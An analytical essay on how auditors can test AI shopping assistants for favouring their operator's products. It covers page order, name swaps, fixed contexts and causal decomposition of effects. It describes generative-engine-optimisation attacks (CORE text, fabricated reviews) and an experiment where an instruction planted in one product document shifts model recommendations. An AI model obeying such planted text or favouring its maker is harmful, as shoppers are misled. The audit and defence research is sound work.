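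The two experiments gave the writer very different amounts of information. CORE used the shopper's query and the competing products, and its most effective versions revised the added text after seeing how the model ranked the list. A real seller rarely knows what else will be on the list. Martinez also notes that CORE can produce fabricated reviews, which the E-GEO rules did not allow. The 80.3% figure shows what added text can do when the ten listed products are known, but it is weak evidence of what honest marketing staff could achieve.

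Optimising a page can also make it less likely to reach the model. Martinez reviews SAGEO Arena, an experiment that included the search and ranking steps. Rewriting only the body text of pages made them about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and reduced their final citations by 6%.

If the operator's speaker ranks first only because it has the best page, that is ordinary marketing rather than favouritism, unless the operator gave its own marketing staff details of the ranking system that it withheld from other sellers. That would be operator favouritism even though the finished text is on the open web, because the advantage comes from the operator's choice. An unusually effective page is not evidence of such access, because CORE's strongest versions required only the ability to submit text and observe the resulting ranking.

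### Text tuned to one assistant

A seller can also tailor its text to one assistant. If most of its customers use ChatGPT, it has a reason to test every draft there. The text may then increase recommendations of its products only in ChatGPT, which would look like favouritism if the seller were OpenAI or an affiliated company.

Bagga and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen. The table gives the average number of places a listing gained or lost when each of three models rewrote it, given the same one-sentence request.

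| Rewritten by | Ranked by GPT-5 | Ranked by Claude | Ranked by Gemini | Ranked by DeepSeek | Ranked by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Claude | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| Gemini | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.23 | +0.59 | +1.02 |

Suppose Anthropic's marketing staff write their product pages with Claude, and the pages behave like these listings. A product would rise 0.72 of a place when Claude ranks it and fall 0.20 of a place when GPT-5 does. An auditor who compared only those two models might conclude that Claude favours Anthropic. Adding DeepSeek and Llama to the comparison would reveal the mistake, because both would raise the product even more than Claude does and neither comes from Anthropic.

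The results don't support a general rule that models prefer their own writing. Of the seven rewriters in the experiment, only GPT-5 and Claude gave their own rewrites the largest gain, and in both cases the lead over the next rewriter was less than a tenth of a place.

Jin and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Claude-4 responded more to added text that set out a line of reasoning, while Gemini-2.5 and Grok-3 responded more to text written like a customer review. A seller could therefore choose a style to suit a particular assistant.

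In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to commercial assistants. They built LIVE-GEO, a public website selling products from 80 invented brands. Each brand offered six versions of one product with the same specifications and almost the same price. The researchers kept the original description and reviews for one version and rewrote the others using five GEO methods, including CORE. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok opened the live pages and ranked the six versions. Five more models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, ranked the same text without using the web.

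CORE's version came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with about 17% by chance. It also led with four of the five other models. But any two of the live assistants chose the same winner for only 48.8% to 66.3% of brands. Kong and colleagues conclude that part of the aggregate gain survives on the live web but most brand-level gains do not. If a speaker leads in one assistant but not in another, that may just be one of these disagreements, so a test of favouritism needs many products.

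There are several reasons to be cautious about CORE's lead. The products within each brand differed only in their text and very slightly in price, so CORE's text was not tested against a better product. The researchers also gave the assistants the page addresses, so the test covered reading live pages but not finding them in a search. They tuned CORE's text using ChatGPT's rankings, but did not do this for the other four methods. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the CORE paper.

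The order of the pages also mattered, and the Gemini results are hard to explain. With equal prices and a random order for each brand, CORE won 82.5% of brands on Gemini. It won only 23.8% when its page was always last and 28.8% when its page was always first. Gemini might favour pages in the middle of a list, or something else might have changed between the runs.

Claude was the exception to CORE's lead. It put the original version first for 44.9% of brands and CORE's version first for only 2.6%, and CORE's version had an average position of 5.56 out of six. In Jin and colleagues' earlier experiment, Claude-4 had been the most responsive of the four models. The newer Claude may be more resistant to this kind of text, but the text also differed, because Jin and colleagues used the target model to write and revise it, while Kong and colleagues used OpenAI's models.

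An auditor who used Claude as the only comparison model would therefore find that most of the other assistants favoured whichever seller used CORE. If that seller were OpenAI, ChatGPT would seem to favour its maker. Using several comparison models from different companies reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it if the text works on some models and not on others.

### Text that lowers a rival

An assistant can also favour its operator's speaker by recommending a rival's speaker less often, but text on the web can produce the same pattern. In the simplest case, a competitor publishes a page that unfairly criticises the rival. Less obviously, a model may respond to an attempt to manipulate it by recommending the rival's speaker less often.

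Paeng gave OpenAI and Anthropic models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and recorded which products they ranked in the top two. Four of the documents covered Edifier, a little-known brand. Paeng then edited one of those four to include an instruction to recommend Edifier's earbuds.

Claude Opus 4.6 put the Edifier product in its top two in 54% of 50 runs with the original documents. Adding the instruction to one document lowered the rate to 8%, and when Paeng also added other promotional text, Opus never chose the product. Replacing the altered document with one about another brand resulted in a rate of 28%, so the instruction lowered the rate more than losing the document did. The same instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 17% to 40%, and the other GPT models also recommended the product more often in related tests. Paeng calls the effect in Claude the "Injection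 Paradox".

The result is strongest for Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 26% to 8%, but it also fell to 8% when Paeng removed the document, so it may have ignored the altered page. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. In tests that combined the instruction with other promotional text, Opus recommended Apple's earbuds less often (from 76% to 42%), but the fall for Samsung's (from 34% to 20%) was not statistically significant. Paeng suggests that safety training causes the effect, but the experiment can't establish this because Claude and GPT models differ in many other ways. The workshop paper also covers only one type of product in one language.

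Suppose the Edifier document belonged to a company that competes with Anthropic. The instruction would make Claude recommend the competitor less often and GPT models recommend it more often. Claude would appear to an auditor to be suppressing its maker's rival, although the rival's own marketing agency might have written the instruction. Someone else could also plant one to harm the rival. Paeng raises this as a technical possibility but doesn't show it working on a live service. The penalty is a real effect of the model, but it isn't favouritism if it falls on any brand with such text. The Apple result suggests that it isn't limited to Edifier.

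Asking the model to be fair does not solve the problem. When Paeng told Opus to judge products on specifications such as battery life and price, the rate recovered only to 36%. In another test, Opus had to report whether each document contained an injection. It found the injection in every run and usually wrote that it would judge the products on their merits, yet it put the Edifier product in the top two in only 4% of runs. An auditor therefore needs to remove the injected text before the model reads it.

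### Taking the writing out of the comparison

One remedy is to replace each seller's page with a table that lists the same attributes for every product. For kitchen speakers, these might be price, size, weight, power, supported music services and warranty length. A table leaves no room for persuasive style or hidden instructions. The auditor should take the values from a source other than the seller's page where possible, because the table would otherwise repeat any false claims made there. It also helps to choose the attributes before seeing any rankings, because the choice can affect which products rank well. Including price, for example, favours cheaper speakers.

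The table leaves out everything that doesn't fit in a column. Professional reviewers may agree that the rival's speaker sounds much better, and owners may report that the operator's fails after a year. If neither fact is in the table and the operator's speaker is cheaper, a sensible model will recommend the operator's. In removing the sellers' influence this way, the auditor has also hidden the best reasons to choose the rival.

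Rewriting every page in one style keeps more of this information. A language model can do the rewriting, but its output needs fact-checking. Kong and colleagues automatically compared the numbers in each description with the product's specifications. This check flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions, including all 80 from the method that adds statistics. On a sample of 50, it agreed with the majority of human reviewers. It did not cover non-numerical claims or the reviews.

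Checking facts without changing the style is also not enough. When Kong and colleagues moved the flagged products to the bottom of ChatGPT's rankings, CORE's share of first places rose from 82.5% to 86.3%. The check had demoted a competitor that relied on unsupported numbers but left the most effective persuasion in place. Filtering out suspicious pages has a different drawback. Li and colleagues trained a defence to demote optimised pages and guide the model's use of the rest. It cut the average success rate of attacks from 50.32% to 6.20%, but also reduced the use of legitimate evidence by about 6%. Rewriting every page avoids having to decide which ones are suspicious.

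Rewriting sources in a uniform style discards information, and the loss is harder to see than when the sources are reduced to a table. A careful review and a careless one can sound equally confident, because the rewrite drops the careful reviewer's account of how the test worked and which results were uncertain. Some seller influence also survives, since a page that lists ten strengths and no weaknesses will still do so in plainer words. The rewriting model can also add its own bias, so an auditor should use a model with no tie to any of the products and hide the brand names from it.

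The third remedy is to give every product the same optimisation, which keeps the pages' content and removes the advantage of having hired better writers. C-SEO Bench, a set of tests that Martinez reviews, gives this some support, because the gains from optimisation shrank as more competitors adopted it. But the same treatment can affect pages differently. When Aggarwal and colleagues applied the same method to all five pages at once, adding citations raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115.1% and lowered that of the first by 30.3%. These changes are relative to each page's own starting share, so the fifth page did not necessarily overtake the first. Still, if the operator's speaker happened to be on the fifth page, the auditor's treatment would increase its visibility.

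Equal optimisation also discards differences in how well sellers explained their products, including those that reflect honest effort. A maker that tested its speaker thoroughly and described the results clearly loses part of its advantage over one that published a single vague paragraph. A rewriter given only that paragraph may also invent details, so this remedy needs fact-checking as much as the uniform rewrite does.

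An auditor can learn more by comparing two of these remedies than by relying on one. Suppose the operator's speaker leads when the model reads either the original pages or the uniform rewrites, but not when it reads the attribute table. Writing style then probably doesn't explain the lead. More likely, the pages contain something the table leaves out, which might be a real advantage, such as independent reviews that praise the speaker's sound.

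## Holding the retrieved pages fixed

Suppose that in a fixed-context test, where every model reads the same pages, the operator's model still recommends the operator's kitchen speaker more often than the benchmark. The case against the operator then runs as follows:

1. Every model and every condition received the same context, apart from any change the auditor made on purpose.
2. That context made no better case for the operator's product than for its rivals.
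3. A model with no tie to the operator would choose the product less often.
4. The configuration that the auditor tested is the one that users meet.

Therefore the remaining tilt belongs to the model or its operator.

The argument needs all four premises. If premise 1 is false, different pages may explain the tilt. If premise 2 is false, the model may be following good evidence. Premise 3 excludes preferences that any model might have, such as one for famous brands, and premise 4 connects the test to the product that people use. Controlling the pages can establish only premises 1 and 2.

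The procedure is to save the full text of the pages, turn off live search, balance the order of the pages, swap the names on them, repeat every run, and add a condition with no documents.

### The same text for every model

Premise 1 can fail even when every assistant visits the same web addresses. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists several ways a page can be damaged before it reaches a model. Malformed or cluttered HTML can break text extraction, and the system may cut a long page short. If one assistant's extractor drops the specifications table from the page for the rival's speaker and another's keeps it, only the second assistant's model receives those specifications. The auditor should therefore save the extracted text and include it in each model's input.

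It's best to save each page's text when it is retrieved. *What Drives AI Citations?* tried to download 39,059 cited addresses with a crawler that obeys robots.txt, and only 63.2% returned usable HTML. An auditor who saves only the addresses and downloads the text later could lose a similar share of pages. The missing pages may also differ in quality from the rest.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, first tried to collect each page with an ordinary request. Where a site blocked this, they used a commercial unblocking service or an Internet Archive snapshot, and they saved the last few pages by hand. An archived page may be out of date. This doesn't affect premise 1 as long as every model gets the same copy, but it can affect premise 2, for example if only the rival's page shows an old, higher price.

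Martinez recommends keeping a hash of the retrieved content where possible. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it almost always changes if even one character of the text does. If the hashes match, the two models were almost certainly sent the same text, but either system may have cut some of it before it reached the model. To check for truncation, a tester can ask each model to copy out the last sentence of the final page.

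Live search has to be off, because otherwise the model may add pages that the auditor never sees. Saved facts about the user and earlier conversations can also make the inputs differ. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* avoided both problems by sending every request as a new call to the model's API, the interface that programs use, with no history or user information. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy but premise 4 harder, because most shoppers use an app that adds its own instructions.

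### Balancing the order

A page's position in the input can affect its rank regardless of its content. When Monaco and colleagues had models rank five product pages, the page they were studying ranked 3.27 on average when it came first in the input and 3.54 when it came last (1 is best). This happened even though the models' instructions stated that the order was random. If an auditor always put the operator's page first and the rival's last, the operator's speaker could gain about a quarter of a position even if the model did not favour the operator. *What Drives AI Citations?* also found that position inflates ChatGPT's preference for the sources that its own search ranks highest.

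The solution is to put every page in every position equally often. With five pages, A to E, this takes only five orders: ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. But B comes directly after A in four of these five, so a model that compares each page with the one before it would still treat B differently. Adding the reverse of each order makes A follow B just as often. Comparing only first place with last place isn't enough, because the effect of position may not change steadily down the list. In Kong and colleagues' tests on Gemini, the CORE page did badly at both ends of the list.

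Random shuffling is a common alternative, but it can go wrong unnoticed. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) shuffled its options using a fixed seed, a starting number meant to make a random order repeatable. But the shuffle also relied on a Python function whose output can change each time the program starts, so different models may have received the same options in different positions. Such differences tend to average out over many questions, but premise 1 may have been false for any particular question. Separately, the paper tested each pair of products in both orders, which took 564 calls per model. An auditor can avoid the problem by writing out the orders before the first run and using them for every model.

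Each order also needs more than one run, since a model can give different answers to an identical input.

### What the test estimates

If the operator's model picks the speaker more often than a comparison model does on the same pages, the difference is an estimate of a controlled direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the average controlled direct effect as

$$\text{CDE}_z(x, x^*; Y) = E(Y_{xz} - Y_{x^*z})$$

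Here $Y$ is the outcome, which is 1 if the answer recommends the speaker and 0 if it doesn't. $X$ is the cause under study, with $x$ standing for the operator's model and $x^*$ for the comparison model. $Z$ is whatever lies between the cause and the outcome, in this case the retrieved context, and $z$ is the set of pages the auditor has chosen. $E$ is the average over questions and runs. The formula subtracts the comparison model's recommendation rate from that of the operator's model when both have read the same pages.

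Pearl illustrates direct effects with employment law. He quotes an American court ruling that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". An applicant's sex might affect their qualifications, which might in turn affect whether they are hired, but a discrimination case is not about this indirect effect. In a shopping assistant, the model's bias can affect recommendations indirectly, through its search queries and the pages they return. Holding the pages fixed blocks this route and leaves only the direct effect.

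The same formula covers a name swap, where $X$ is the name on the page and the model and the rest of the text stay the same. Changing the model and changing the name can give different results. Suppose the operator's model gives more weight to small size than other models do, and the operator's speaker happens to be the smallest. Changing the model will produce a gap, but changing the name won't, because the operator's model would pick the smallest speaker under any name. An auditor who only compares models could mistake this difference in how models weigh size for bias toward the operator's brand.

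The size of the effect also depends on which pages the auditor holds fixed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no effect on this patient if doctors withhold aspirin, but it does if they keep the aspirin at a normal dose. A model's preference for its maker's speaker could work similarly. If the model must choose from the pages and none of them mentions the speaker, it can't pick the speaker, however strong the preference. If every page calls the speaker the best on the market, all the models may pick it, and the auditor again won't detect the preference. A finding of no direct effect therefore applies only to pages like the ones the auditor used.

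### Dividing a gap between model and pages

The following example uses invented numbers. An auditor lets the operator's model and a comparison model each search for pages, saves both sets, and then gives both sets to both models. The table shows how often each model recommends the operator's speaker.

| | On the pages the operator's model found | On the pages the comparison model found |
|---|---|---|
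| Operator's model | 60% | 45% |
| Comparison model | 42% | 30% |

Someone using the two assistants normally would see only the 60% and the 30%, a gap of 30 points. With the other two figures, which come from the fixed-context test, it is possible to work out how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the pages.

The auditor can do this in two orders, both starting from the comparison assistant's rate of 30%. Replacing the model first raises the rate to 45%, and then replacing the pages raises it to 60%, so the model and the pages each account for 15 points. Replacing the pages first raises the rate to 42%, and then replacing the model raises it to 60%, so the model accounts for 18 points and the pages for 12.

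$$30 = \underbrace{(45-30)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(60-45)}_{\text{pages}} = \underbrace{(60-42)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(42-30)}_{\text{pages}}$$

The two answers differ by 3 points because the model and the pages interact. The operator's pages raise the rate by 15 points for the operator's model but by only 12 for the comparison model.

$$60 - 45 - 42 + 30 = 3$$

Those 3 points appear only when the operator's model reads the operator's pages. The pages might, for instance, mention the speaker more often, which would give the model's preference more chances to affect the answer. Neither cause produces the 3 points alone, so the auditor attributes them to whichever one they change second.

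When the comparison assistant is the baseline, the 15-point rise from 30% to 45% is what Pearl calls the natural direct effect, because the pages are the ones the comparison model would have found. The 12-point rise from 30% to 42% is the natural indirect effect. Together they account for 27 points of the gap, and the interaction between the model and the pages accounts for the other 3. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains, Pearl took the direct effect from earlier work by Robins and Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect. In linear models it is the same as the controlled direct effect. If the effects of the model and the pages simply added together, the interaction would be zero and both ways of dividing the gap would agree.

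Natural effects are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. The task is easier for an auditor of language models, who can save the comparison model's pages and give them to the operator's model. But the same question can bring back different pages each time. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) allows for this variation by describing the natural direct effect as the result of changing the cause while the intermediate variable still varies as it would at baseline. For the speaker, this means running the comparison model's search many times and testing the operator's model on the whole collection, since any one set of pages might be unusual.

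Which figure to use depends on the decision. A regulator might want to know what would happen if the operator kept the same pages but switched to an unaffiliated model. The rate would fall 18 points, from 60% to 42%. A rival considering using the operator's model with its own pages should look at the 15-point rise from 30% to 45%. An operator could truthfully publish only the 15-point figure and a critic only the 18-point one, which is a good reason to publish all four rates. Martinez recommends that researchers state which effect they want to measure before they collect data, which would also stop them from picking the more convenient figure afterwards.

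The 12 or 15 points that come from the pages may still include bias from the operator's model, because that model wrote the queries that found them. A test that gives every model the same fixed set of pages doesn't measure this effect, which may be large. When *What Drives AI Citations?* compared pages from the same website, the results of ChatGPT's own searches explained 32% of the variation in how often it cited them, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. These figures are for citations, not recommended products, but they suggest that much is decided before the model starts to write.

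### Changing only the names

In the second of their two studies, Monaco and colleagues swapped names on fixed pages. They used 24 Italian shopping questions, six each on sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. For each question, they took the full text of five product pages from brands' official sites. They chose as the target the page whose average rank in a trial run was closest to third, so that it could move up or down. They kept the other four pages unchanged throughout.

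The researchers replaced every name on the target page with a placeholder, including product codes, technology names and the web address. They then filled in the placeholders to make five versions of the page that differed only in the names. One version had the true brand and product, and another had the true brand with an invented product. Two versions paired the invented product with other real brands, one better known than the true brand and one less known. The last version had an invented brand and the invented product.

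They also tested whether the writing mattered by comparing the original text with three rewrites by GPT-5.5. One was meant to have a clearer structure, one more fluent prose and one a more authoritative tone. The rewrites had to keep every fact and stay within 15% of the original length, and DeepSeek checked them for added or missing facts.

GPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek models then ranked the five pages with search switched off. The pages appeared in ten balanced orders, and each order was run twice. The main design produced 38,400 rankings (24 questions × 5 sets of names × 4 texts × 20 runs × 4 models).

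| Comparison on the target page | Positions gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True brand and product, against invented brand and product | +0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand, against invented brand (invented product in both) | +0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| True product name, against invented product name (true brand in both) | +0.14 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Less-known real brand, against invented brand (invented product in both) | +0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
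| Better-known real brand, against less-known real brand (invented product in both) | +0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
| Rewritten text, against original text | +0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

The target page had an average rank of 3.21 under its true names and 3.65 under invented ones. True names improved its rank with all four models, from 0.24 positions on DeepSeek to 0.57 on GPT, and in all four sectors. The interval is wide despite the 38,400 rankings because the experiment had only 24 questions, and the gain varied a great deal between them. With the original text, the gain was more than 1.3 positions for three target pages (Montblanc, Allianz Direct and Veratour). No single question was responsible for the result, since leaving out any one of them still gave an average gain of 0.39 to 0.49.

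None of the 24 target brands belongs to a company that made one of the models, so operator favouritism can't explain the 0.44-position difference. But if an auditor tests for favouritism by replacing the operator's name with an invented one, the speaker may drop by about this much just because the model has never seen the new name. Another real brand is a better replacement, because even the less-known brands ranked above the invented ones, and the difference between the better-known and less-known brands was small and not statistically significant.

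The tiny effect of the rewrites is reassuring about honest marketing, since CORE's much larger gains came from text that didn't have to preserve the facts. The rewrites also helped no more on GPT than on the other models, even though GPT-5.5 wrote them. But these were general improvements in style, and a seller who repeatedly tests text on one assistant might still get larger gains.

### Pages that models recognise without the name

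Removing the names from a page doesn't always stop a model from recognising the brand. Monaco and colleagues blanked out all the names on each target page and asked the models which real brand it belonged to. The models answered correctly in 38% of cases. They never recognised the brand on four of the pages, but always did on the two from The Ordinary, a skincare brand.

This matters for premise 1 because two models given identical text can still have different information. Gemini recognised the brand in 65% of its answers and DeepSeek in 14%. If an auditor gave both models an "anonymous" page about the operator's speaker, Gemini might identify the brand while DeepSeek did not. Any difference in their rankings could then come from differences in their prior information about the product.

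Recognition could distort the result of a name swap in either direction. A model that recognises the disguised product may still rank it partly on its true brand, which would make the name appear to matter less than it does. Or the model may detect that the text doesn't fit the name and give the page less weight, which would exaggerate the effect. Monaco and colleagues estimated that a mismatched real brand lowered a product by 0.08 positions, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

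They also give reasons to think that recognition had little effect on their main result. The 38% is an upper bound, because asking for the brand invites a guess and the ranking task does not. No ranking answer mentioned the original brand when the page carried another name. The gain from the true brand was also almost unrelated to how often the models recognised the page, with a rank correlation of 0.10. But with only 24 questions, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The product name did have a larger effect where recognition was higher. The effect was 0.03 positions on the 11 questions where the models recognised the page at most a quarter of the time, and 0.24 on the other 13.

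An assistant maker's own products may be especially hard to disguise. A smart speaker's page describes its voice assistant, the phrase that wakes it and the services it works with. These details reveal the maker, but removing them would also remove much of what a shopper needs to know. An auditor can at least run the recognition test on every model and report results separately for recognised and unrecognised pages.

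### Pages that make a better case for one product

Even if every model receives the same pages, those pages can be lopsided. Suppose the fixed set contains four reviews of the operator's speaker and one of the rival's. If the operator's model picks the operator's speaker in 80% of answers, that is far more than an even split, but premise 2 is false and the reviews may explain the difference.

Premise 2 is needed even when the auditor compares two models that read the same lopsided pages. The pages' effect would cancel out of the comparison if all models responded to them in the same way, but Claude ranked CORE's text low while other assistants favoured it.

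An auditor needs to match the amount of coverage each product gets as well as its tone. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) asked five models to choose between products under a rule that made one of them the correct answer, then added reviews of attributes that the rule didn't cover. The reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing an inferior product. Moving the review from the best product to an inferior one shifted the choice by 16.89 percentage points, while replacing criticism with praise shifted it by only 2.19. An inferior product did better when it had a review, even a critical one. The four-to-one set would therefore probably favour the operator's speaker even if two of its four reviews were negative.

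The increase was also larger for products that broke a firm requirement than for products that met the requirements but cost more (13.5 points versus 8.1). So irrelevant coverage affects more than choices between similarly suitable products. A review of a $130 speaker might make a model more likely to recommend that speaker to a shopper with a $100 limit.

Swapping the names of two products deals with much of this, because each name gets the better pages half the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model must choose between two speakers, one with a strong description and one with a weak one. It picks the operator's speaker in 70% of runs when the operator's name is on the strong description, and in 40% when the name is on the weak one. The rival therefore wins 60% of runs when it has the strong description, so the same description does 10 points better with the operator's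 name. Without the swap, the auditor would have seen only the 70% and might have blamed the model for all 20 points above an even split.

There is some disagreement about how closely the products should match. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, argue that one product should be slightly better. If it is much better, a capable model will pick it whatever biases it has, and those biases will stay hidden. If the products are equal, the choice becomes random and it is impossible to tell bias from noise. The benchmark counts how many of the user's requirements each product meets and keeps the gap within a small limit:

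$$0 < S(o^*|q) - S(o_i|q) \leq \epsilon$$

$S$ is the number of requirements in the request $q$ that a product meets, $o^*$ is the best product, $o_i$ is any alternative, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap allowed. In the shopping tasks, the best product met every requirement and each alternative missed exactly one.

The warning about large gaps is sound, but the warning about equal products is too strong for tests that swap product names. Over many balanced runs, a model with no preference should choose two equal products about equally often, so a consistent preference for one name can be measured. Monaco and colleagues found such a preference on pages that were identical except for the names.

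A small gap between the products is still useful because it shows whether the bias would leave the shopper with a worse one. An auditor could make the operator's speaker fail one requirement, such as support for the user's music service, and have the rival's speaker meet them all. If the operator's model still picks its maker's speaker more often than other models do, the difference can't be explained by the pages showing that speaker to be a better match. But counting requirements treats them all as equally important. A speaker slightly over budget at $101 and a speaker too big for the kitchen counter each fail one requirement, and most shoppers would care much more about the size.

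### Taking the documents away

The no-document condition shows what a model recommends from parametric memory alone. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* gives an idea of the scale required. It gave each of six models the same short request 40 times for each of five product categories, with web search and other external retrieval switched off, for a total of 1,200 lists.

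Paeng checked whether recommendations of the Edifier earbuds in his experiment depended on the documents by asking GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to recommend earbuds 100 times each without any. Neither model ever put the Edifier product in its top two, compared with rates of 17% and 14% with the 40 original documents. For these two models, Edifier's place in the recommendations therefore depended on the documents. Paeng didn't run this check on the other five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which reacted most strongly to the hidden instruction. A result of 0 in 100 also doesn't rule out a low rate, since a product with a true 3% chance of making the top two would miss it in all 100 runs about one time in twenty.

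The same runs show how much two models' recommendations can differ before the models read anything. GPT-4o-mini put Apple's earbuds in its top two in every run, while Haiku did so in 58% of runs and chose Samsung's more often (75%). Apple made neither model, but if it had made GPT-4o-mini, the 42-point gap on its earbuds would look like strong evidence of favouritism.

A low rate without documents doesn't show that the operator's model is unbiased. The model might never mention its maker's new speaker from memory but still favour it once a page mentions it. A high rate doesn't show how much memory contributes when the model also has documents. Suppose the operator's model recommends the speaker in 50% of answers without documents and 60% with them. The auditor can't attribute 50 points to memory and 10 to the pages, because the pages might have produced the 60% on their own. To find out,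 the auditor has to change the pages as well. If the rate stays close to 60% when the pages clearly favour the rival, something in the model is probably overriding them. If the rate falls to 10%, the original pages were responsible for most of the recommendations.

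## Preferences that act through the model's own searches

Holding the retrieved pages fixed hides any preference that shaped the search. Suppose a shopper asks the operator's assistant for a kitchen speaker, and the model searches by name for the speaker made by its own developer but not for any rival's. The results will be mostly about that speaker, and even a model with no preference might recommend it from those results.

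A fixed-context test may then find no difference between the models, whether it uses those pages or a balanced set, even though shoppers who use the assistant still get a biased answer. A null result therefore clears the model only of bias in writing the answer, and doesn't rule out that the operator is responsible for the bias shoppers see.

The seriousness of this objection depends on whether models put brand names from parametric memory into their search queries, and whether doing so changes their recommendations.

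### Brand names in the first query

The first query is the most informative because the model writes it before it has any search results. If that query contains a brand the user didn't mention, the name must have come from training, the system prompt or saved information about the user.

In *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, Mohanadasan read the search queries ChatGPT sent in response to his questions in July 2026. When he asked for the best AI note-taking app, the first query named seven products he hadn't mentioned, and ChatGPT then searched several of their makers' websites. In 21 of 27 conversations, the first query contained brands he hadn't typed. The names could change between runs. A question about accounting software produced six vendors the first time and only QuickBooks the second.

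All of this comes from one account in Dubai, and some of the queries reflected that location, so personalisation may explain some of the names. Mohanadasan also sells search-optimisation services. He reports that brands named in a query appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the material ChatGPT fetched. This doesn't show that the query caused the recommendation, because a model might name a brand in both places for the same reason. According to PPC Land, he revised the article's headline a week after publication, following further tests.

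In the first of their two studies, Monaco and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample. They sorted brands into fifths by popularity and measured what share of the brands in GPT-5.5's answers had already appeared in its first search. For travel questions, the share rose from 7% in the least popular fifth to 45% in the most popular. For insurance, it rose from 1% to 8%. The rise was significant only in these two of the four sectors.

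*What Drives AI Citations?* links the names more directly to memory. With search off, the small model behind the paper's ChatGPT data first listed the brands it would recommend for each question. With search on, it wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases if it had named that brand from memory for the same question, and in 11% if it hadn't. Some of this gap may exist because certain brands suit a question better. But the model added brands to only 3% of its queries in a niche software market where it had little memory of the vendors, compared with 28% for home internet. This fits the explanation that the names come from memory.

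None of these studies tested whether a model searches for its own maker's products more often than other models do. They show only that a preference could act through the queries. A test would also need to account for how often each model names brands in general. In the home internet data, ChatGPT added a brand to 28% of its queries and Gemini to only 5%, so ChatGPT could search for OpenAI's products more often than Gemini does just because it searches for every brand more often. A fairer measure is the share of a model's brand-naming queries that name its maker's products.

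### From the query to the recommendation

Monaco and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question and found that the more similar the search queries were, the more similar the brands were. They had expected queries to affect an answer's sources but not its brands, because they thought the brands came mostly from memory. For GPT, the relationship was almost as steep for brands as for sources (slopes of 3.57 and 4.10 on the same scale). When they removed brand names from the queries before comparing them, the slope for brands was still 3.05.

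The researchers conclude that this is hard to explain if brands come only from the model's memory. The finding also strengthens the objection to fixed contexts by suggesting that a query's wording matters. But the evidence is observational, so the queries may not cause the picks. A model's focus on low prices in one run may lead it both to search for cheap products and to pick cheap brands.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested where a bias enters. They gave ten models the same search tool and 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 very short documents. In one part, they compared runs where the user suggested a wrong answer with runs where the user suggested nothing. They recorded whether the model's searches returned any document supporting the right answer and whether the final answer was correct.

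| Model | Fall in correct answers (points) | Fall in searches that found opposing evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |

The suggestion changed what the two GPT models found. MiniMax and Haiku found the opposing evidence as often as before but gave more wrong answers. A test that gave every model the same documents could detect the problem in MiniMax and Haiku, but it would miss the change in the GPT models' searches. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the two newest Claude models with usable results, did not become less accurate. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also distinguishes bias in how a model selects evidence from bias in how it interprets it.

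Xiao and Yu also found that the order of search results mattered more when models searched for themselves. Putting the document for the wrong answer first increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the researchers supplied all the evidence themselves, they detected an order effect in only one of the ten models. The searches returned short snippets, while the supplied evidence consisted of full documents, so searching may not account for the whole difference. Still, an auditor who finds no order effect on fixed pages shouldn't assume there is none in the live assistant.

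These results are an analogy for favouritism rather than evidence of it, because the wrong idea came from the user, not from training, and the documents had nothing to do with brands.

### Comparing answers with search on and off

Monaco and colleagues tried to measure the web's contribution by switching search off and seeing what changed in the answers to 80 Italian shopping questions. They asked each question alone and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer, ten times with search on and ten times with it off. Across three engines (GPT, Gemini and Perplexity), this produced 19,200 answers.

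They measured a brand's popularity by $v$, the average number of monthly Google searches for its name in Italy, and fitted a line to the rate at which answers mentioned each brand:

$$\text{mention rate} = a + b \log_{10}(1 + v)$$

The slope $b$ is how many percentage points the mention rate rises when a brand has ten times as many searches. It was 0.87 with search off and 0.89 with search on. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.07, so turning on search hardly changed popular brands' advantage on average.

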